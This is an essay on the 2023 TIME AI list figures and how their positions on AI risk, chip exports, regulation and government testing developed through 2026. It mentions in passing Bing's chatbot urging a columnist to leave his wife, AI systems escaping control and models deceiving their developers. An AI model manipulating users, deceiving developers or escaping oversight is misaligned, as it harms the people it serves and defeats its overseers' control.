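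Karp made the case more bluntly in a July 2023 New York Times essay. He compared the moment to the dawn of nuclear weapons and argued that America's adversaries wouldn't pause to debate whether to build military AI. In *Palantir’s Alex Karp promotes the A.I. military-industrial complex*, Meyer (2023) saw many reasons for caution. Karp did want limits on AI connecting itself to power grids, defence networks and air traffic control. As Fortune put it, his support for a strong military is "not coincidentally" good for Palantir's business.

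The best reply to Wang and Karp is that a race makes everyone less safe, including the winner. A government that fears falling behind will skip tests, and its rival will do the same. An unreliable weapon or an AI system that escapes control also endangers the country that built it. The Chinese government has its own reasons to avoid both.

Wang himself later came to hold a version of this view. In January 2025 he bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the AI war. Two months later he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues against a secret government project to build superhuman AI first, because China would detect it and might sabotage the data centers or start a war. It favors a stand-off in which each side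 knows that the other would disrupt any bid for dominance. This was the most marked change of view among the 17, though Wang still wanted America to compete in areas such as chips and drones. In June 2025 he joined Meta to lead its effort to build superintelligence.

Hoffman moved a little in the other direction. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, he took it as proof that the United States had to stay ahead, according to *Reid Hoffman’s new book touts humanity’s ‘superagency’ over AI* (Goldman, 2025).

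Arguments about national survival can also make ordinary harms seem unimportant. Scale relied on more than 200,000 people in Africa, Asia and Latin America to label data, and TIME noted reports that Scale paid some of them less than a dollar an hour. A spokesperson said the company reviewed pay every quarter to keep it fair and competitive.

### Lee, and the seven with little on record

Lee, an investor, wrote in 2018 that AGI was decades away. By 2023 he thought it was "within grasp", or already here by some measures, and he had just started a company, 01.AI, to build language models in China. He told TIME that AI able to discover new things might also discover new ways to harm people, manipulate them for profit or create weapons. "A lot more needs to be done," he said. TIME's reporter followed his warnings with a call for regulation that would preserve AI's benefits, but didn't quote Lee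 naming any particular law.

Being on the list is not evidence that Robin Li, Kevin Scott, Jaime Teevan, Sandra Rivera, Clara Shih, Raquel Urtasun or Daniel Gross held any particular view on catastrophic risk. Scott signed the Statement, but in his profile TIME mentioned only that he called one notorious chat an "outlier". In that chat, Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged a New York Times columnist to leave his wife. Shih talked to TIME about business risks. Salesforce's products masked sensitive information in users' requests, and she was "cautiously optimistic" about jobs because no team that she knew of was short of things to do. Urtasun told TIME that Waabi tests its driving software on simulated accidents because causing real ones would be unethical.

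Li told TIME that a Chinese government task force on language models, which Baidu helped to lead, had moved towards building models more than regulating them. In TIME's *Sandra Rivera*, Rivera spoke of strong Chinese interest in AI at a time of American export limits. The Computing Research Association, on whose board Teevan sat, celebrated her selection in Hazenbush (2023), *Time100 AI List Features CRA Board Member Jaime Teevan*. In 2024, before his move to Meta, Gross co-founded Safe Superintelligence, whose name suggests some concern about safety but is hardly a statement of his views.

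### Huang against Amodei

In 2023 Huang objected to specific rules. The Biden administration had stopped Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips to China, and TIME's *Jensen Huang* quotes him warning of "enormous damage to American companies" if they couldn't trade there. Two years later he was arguing with the head of Anthropic about whether AI was dangerous at all, or at least about who should be trusted with it.

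In May 2025 Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Asked about this in Paris in June, Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and accused Amodei of believing that "AI is so scary that only they should do it". Huang argued that safe development should happen in the open, not "in a dark room", so that others can check the work, as they do in medical research.

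Anthropic answered that Amodei had never claimed that only his company could build safe AI, and that he wanted transparency rules for all developers, including Anthropic. Amodei was angrier in July, when he called Huang's charge an outrageous lie on Alex Kantrowitz's podcast. He added that he understood the harm slower progress does because his father had died of an illness that became far more curable a few years later.

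Amodei was right that he hadn't said what Huang attributed to him, but Huang's underlying worry is more reasonable. If people believe that AI is very dangerous, they will probably want fewer companies to build it, and Anthropic would expect to be one of those that remain. But Huang also ignored that publishing safety tests, which Amodei was asking for, lets others check the work.

Huang and Amodei also disagreed about selling chips to China, where both had clearer interests. Fortune's *Jensen Huang* reported that Nvidia recorded a $5 billion write-down in 2025 after the Trump administration restricted its sales to China. The White House later changed course. Amodei wanted tighter limits, since chips are what Chinese labs most lack. At Davos in January 2026, he compared selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

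Huang has replied that controls push Chinese customers towards Chinese chips. Li's comments to TIME in 2023 support this argument, because Li expected domestic chips to become "a viable option" if the barriers kept rising. Huang and Amodei may both be right, over different periods. Controls can slow Chinese labs for some years while also helping to create Nvidia's future competitors. Whether they are worthwhile depends largely on how soon one thinks decisive AI will arrive, and Amodei expects it very soon. Despite the disagreement, Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

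### Would rules prevent harm or protect big companies?

Andreessen, Ng and Huang all suspect that safety rules would mainly help the companies that ask for them. The European Union's privacy law, which took effect in 2018, provides good evidence that this can happen. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites then cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% in the short run, and that the market for those suppliers became 17% more concentrated, with Google gaining relative to its rivals. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated that the law drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the rate of new releases. Compliance takes a much larger share of a small company's income than of Google's.

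That law applied to nearly every business that handled personal data, whereas most proposed AI safety rules would apply only to the few developers of very large models. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Andreessen's firm and Ng opposed it, as did OpenAI, Google and Meta. Those three companies would probably have supported the bill if it had mainly protected large companies from competition. Musk supported it, and Anthropic gave it lukewarm support after it was amended.

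Ng proposed regulating the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. He argued that an electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and nobody holds its manufacturer responsible for every use. This approach works well for lending or medical advice, where a regulator can inspect a known company's service, but badly for a model that could help anyone plan a cyberattack or design a virus, because attackers won't seek a regulator's approval. Ng has since acknowledged the cybersecurity risks, R&D World reported, though he still accuses the leading labs of spreading fear to "drive laws that crack down on open-weight models", meaning models whose trained parameters anyone can download.

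The objection is therefore stronger against some rules than others. A licence to build AI, which Altman proposed in 2023, would give incumbents a real advantage, and making developers liable for every copy of an open model might end open release altogether. Requiring developers to test the largest models and publish the results would cost much less, hardly affect start-ups, and provide some of the evidence that Andreessen said was missing.

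### Money for elections

Andreessen's campaign against regulation has become far better funded since TIME described it. In August 2025 his firm helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC, with more than $100 million in commitments. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Greg Brockman of OpenAI was another major backer, so lab heads and investors aren't neatly divided over regulation. The group wants a single national framework instead of separate state laws, which is a fair aim for small companies that would struggle to follow 50 sets of rules.

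Its choice of first target is harder to defend on those grounds. In November 2025 it announced a campaign against Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress, who had sponsored a state law requiring only the largest AI developers to write safety plans and report serious incidents. The law would have spared nearly all the start-ups that Andreessen says he wants to protect. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

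## The government officials, whom TIME listed as Shapers

Seven of the Shapers held public posts in September 2023. That count excludes Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office in 2022, because she is listed as a researcher and policy adviser in the copy of the list published by the Daily Tribune, a Philippine newspaper.

| Official | Post in September 2023 | What the post allowed |
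|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair, Frontier AI Taskforce, United Kingdom | Hiring researchers and spending £100 million, but not regulating companies |
| Margrethe Vestager | Executive vice-president, European Commission | Proposing EU laws, which the Parliament and member states then had to pass |
| Anna Eshoo | Member, US House of Representatives | Introducing bills, with one vote out of 435 |
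| Ted Lieu | Member, US House of Representatives | The same |
| Elham Tabassi | Associate director, National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Writing standards that nobody had to follow |
| Audrey Tang | Minister of digital affairs, Taiwan | Running a ministry |
| Omar Al Olama | Minister of state for AI, United Arab Emirates | Coordinating AI policy across the government |

The officials favoured different remedies. Testing shows a government what a model can do, but a tester without legal powers can't stop a company from releasing it. A law can stop a release, but it takes years to write. Voluntary standards are quicker, but companies can ignore them. Public consultation can establish what people want from AI, but not whether a model will behave that way.

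### Testing models inside the British government

Hogarth had invested in more than 50 AI companies, and what he learned from the people building them made him uncomfortable. In April 2023 he wrote in the Financial Times that the corporate race towards "God-like" AI could, at worst, cause the "obsolescence or destruction of the human race". Two months later the government put him in charge of the taskforce. According to TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023), he took no salary and agreed to sell his stakes in companies that built large models or safety tools for them. Tech Monitor reported that ministers had modelled the taskforce on the Covid vaccine taskforce so that it could make decisions and spend money faster than an ordinary department.

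The taskforce concentrated on more immediate risks than Hogarth's essay had. He told TIME that better coding tools would also help people carry out cyberattacks, and he planned to study whether AI makes dangerous pathogens easier to design. He accepted that a government couldn't compete with companies that spent $100 million on a single training run, but he thought safety research was cheap enough for a government to do well.

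Hogarth's main difficulty was getting access to AI companies' models. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced in June that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models. Two months later, Hogarth wouldn't tell TIME what access the government had, if any. By the end of October, he had tripled the research team's capacity and had 11 partner organisations, according to his progress report (Hogarth, 2023).

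In November 2023 the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, with Hogarth as chair. In February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. By then the access problem had eased, because Anthropic and OpenAI had both let the institute test models before release. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some led to fixes. This is OpenAI's own account, but it is good evidence that government testing can make a product safer.

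Governments can also learn from the tests how long they have to prepare. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. So if a closed model becomes dangerously good at hacking, defenders may have only about half a year before anyone can download a similar one.

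The institute is still a directorate of the science department and has no power to block a release. Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, published in October, whether it was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew, and described it as treading a delicate path. Its reliance on the companies' cooperation is probably part of the difficulty. The government has, however, given it more senior staff. *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (Cabinet Office, 2026) announced that Leung would also be security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, a newer body with a confusingly similar name.

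### The EU AI Act

Vestager was in charge of the Commission's digital policy when it proposed the AI Act in 2021. She worried most about the harm AI could do to individuals. In Axios' *AI is repeating A-bomb's story, says EU tech overseer* (2024) she spoke of "individual existential risks" from software that decides on people's job applications, mortgages and medical treatment. She thought that dealing with these first would better prepare society for threats to humanity.

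The Act has a similar emphasis. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets demanding rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit and education. Developers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, check the quality of their data and make human oversight possible. The Parliament and the member states later added a chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, to the Commission's proposal, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The chapter requires developers of the largest models to test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

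In May 2023, Vestager expected the law to take effect in two and a half to three years at best, which she called "way too late", and she wanted companies to adopt a voluntary code within months, as The New Daily's *‘We need to act now’* (2023) reported. The G7 countries agreed on such a code that October.

Even her best case was too hopeful for the high-risk rules. The Act came into force in August 2024, but in 2026 the EU postponed most of these rules by 16 months, to December 2027, and others to August 2028 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The amendments also simplified compliance for small organisations and extended the Act's bans to sexual deepfakes made without consent (ALFIE, *EU AI Act implementation*). Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act regulates too much and had hoped for real cuts, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in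 *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026).

The EU has therefore ended up with nearly the reverse of Vestager's order. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Most of the protections against her "individual" risks are still a year away.

Four months of enforcement is too little to show whether the Act makes frontier models safer. The Act has already had some influence, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a code of practice in 2025 that sets out how to comply, though Meta refused to sign. Shortly before leaving the Commission at the end of November 2024, Vestager told MLex that Europe should embrace AI but still had "time to do it in a proper way".

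### Eshoo and Lieu in Congress

Eshoo and Lieu wanted a bipartisan commission of experts to recommend how the United States should regulate AI. Eshoo thought legislators had to understand the technology first. As co-chair of the Congressional AI Caucus, she had invited Sam Altman and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark to brief members and their staff, according to TIME's *Anna Eshoo*. Both men knew the technology well, but they also ran companies that Congress might regulate. The most specific danger in her profile is that AI might help someone develop new pathogens. One of her bills would have required a federal agency to study that risk.

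Lieu is one of the few members of Congress with a computer science degree. He told TIME that AI would soon be like a "supersonic jet engine" with a personality. He had signed the Statement on AI Risk, yet he was cautious about regulation. He thought the United States should avoid a rule that would harm innovation if other countries weren't adopting it, unless it had no choice.

He preferred to start with narrow problems, and his narrowest proposal got furthest. It was a bill he co-sponsored to prevent AI from launching a nuclear weapon by itself. Congress didn't pass it, but a December 2024 defence law made it American policy that AI must not weaken human control over the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. A month earlier, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should control any decision to use them.

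Congress had not created the commission by January 2025, when Eshoo retired. Her bill for a national AI research resource, which would have given outside researchers access to data and computing power, had passed a House committee in September 2024, according to AIP's *Anna Eshoo*, but had gone no further. The National Science Foundation started a pilot version of the resource without the bill.

Lieu later co-chaired a bipartisan House task force, which produced more than 80 recommendations, and then a commission of House Democrats. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu said the commission would meet throughout 2026. By then, much of the argument in Congress had shifted to whether states could regulate AI. Chow (2025) reported in *Marsha Blackburn* that Republicans came very close to freezing state rules for ten years in the summer of 2025. Lieu later joined two colleagues in objecting to a bill that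 would override state laws on AI development for three years.

### How NIST's voluntary framework works

Before ChatGPT existed, Congress used a defence law for 2021 to tell NIST, a federal agency that develops measurements and standards, to write a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. Tabassi led the work, and NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023.

The framework divides the job into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose a hospital wants software to decide which patients doctors should see first. The hospital would do the following:

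- **Govern:** make particular people responsible for the software and decide how much risk is acceptable.
- **Map:** write down what the software is for, who will use it and whom it could hurt.
- **Measure:** test it, for example by checking whether it misses serious illness more often in women than in men.
- **Manage:** rank the risks by likelihood and severity, then fix, restrict or abandon the software, and keep checking it if it goes into use.

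NIST's framework sets no threshold that an AI system must meet. Tabassi said in TIME's article *Elham Tabassi* that each organisation has to know its own "risk appetite", because no single rule suits every use. Facial recognition, for instance, is much riskier when police use it than when it unlocks a phone. She also thought that nobody could build a system with zero risk. According to the framework, developers should stop work if catastrophic risks are present, but developers judge for themselves whether such risks exist. A company could carry out all four of the framework's functions, accept a very high risk and still truthfully say it had used the framework.

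There is little evidence of the framework's effect. Tabassi said it was "very difficult to measure how a voluntary tool is being used". She could point to Microsoft, which had said it followed the framework, and to the Department of Labor, which was adapting it, but neither example shows that the framework made anyone safer. In July 2024 NIST added a supplement on generative AI with 12 risks and more than 200 suggested actions. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 gives companies that follow the framework a possible defence in court.

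NIST had meanwhile started testing models itself. The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute there in November 2023. In February 2025, when the institute's future was in doubt under Donald Trump, Lieu argued that the executive branch would have to run it if Congress funded it (Axios, 2025). The Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In July, Trump's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework.

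The center's testing has had clearer results than the framework. In September 2025, OpenAI credited the center with finding two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and said it fixed them within one business day. In February 2026, the center began an initiative on standards for AI agents. Tabassi has left NIST and directs the AI and Emerging Technology Initiative at Brookings, a think tank in Washington, according to Lawfare's *Elham Tabassi*.

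### Public participation in Taiwan

Tang wanted ordinary people to help decide how AI should behave. Otherwise, she said in TIME's *Audrey Tang*, "a few engineers in the top labs" would decide. In 2023 she worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a policy organisation, on online forums called Alignment Assemblies. A chatbot presented participants with different arguments, and they then said whether they agreed with statements such as "AI development should be slowed down by governments". Tang was also concerned about communities, such as Indigenous nations, whose norms differ from the assumptions in mainstream models, and she wanted developers to retrain or adapt models for them.

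Taiwan had consulted the public in a similar way about Uber in 2015 and used the recommendations in its policy. In 2024 Tang's ministry did so again about fraudulent advertisements that used deepfakes of famous people. It sent text messages to 200,000 people, and about 450 volunteers discussed the problem online in small groups. A law passed that summer required platforms to verify who was paying for advertisements.

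Anthropic, a frontier lab, has also used the method. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to ask about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the results using Constitutional AI. That model was less biased than one trained on the company's own principles and about as good at language and mathematics. Anthropic later used one principle from the exercise, on disability rights, for Claude. The effect was real but small, and the company chose which principle to keep.

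Consultation is a good way to settle questions of value, such as how a chatbot should treat disabled people, but it helps little with the technical problem of models that may deceive their developers. Tang left the ministry in 2024 and is now Taiwan's cyber ambassador-at-large, according to Columbia SIPA's *Audrey Tang*.

### Al Olama's global treaty

Al Olama, who became the world's first AI minister in 2017, at first thought the Emirates could govern AI alone, but by 2023 he was certain that no country could. In TIME's *Omar Al Olama*, he said he wanted a "global treaty that includes everyone" and a body like the United Nations, in which Chinese, American and Emirati scientists would keep track of what AI could do. He was most worried about misinformation, and gave the example of a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon that briefly affected the American stock market.

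That May, he had told The National (2023) that AI needed oversight as rigorous as the monitoring of uranium enrichment. In November he told Al-Monitor (2023) that "regulating everything that has the word AI in it" was a non-starter. The two remarks are compatible if strict oversight covers only the most dangerous systems. The uranium comparison fits the data centers that train frontier models, which are large and hard to hide, but inspectors can't track copies of a trained model the way they track uranium.

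Al Olama was still a minister in 2025, when the United Nations created a panel of 40 experts, close to the scientific body he had described, alongside a regular dialogue between governments. The panel can publish assessments but can't inspect anyone, and the United States voted against appointing its members. There is no global treaty. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain could use its G20 presidency to seek international guardrails against losing control of AI, but that it needs support from both the United States and China.
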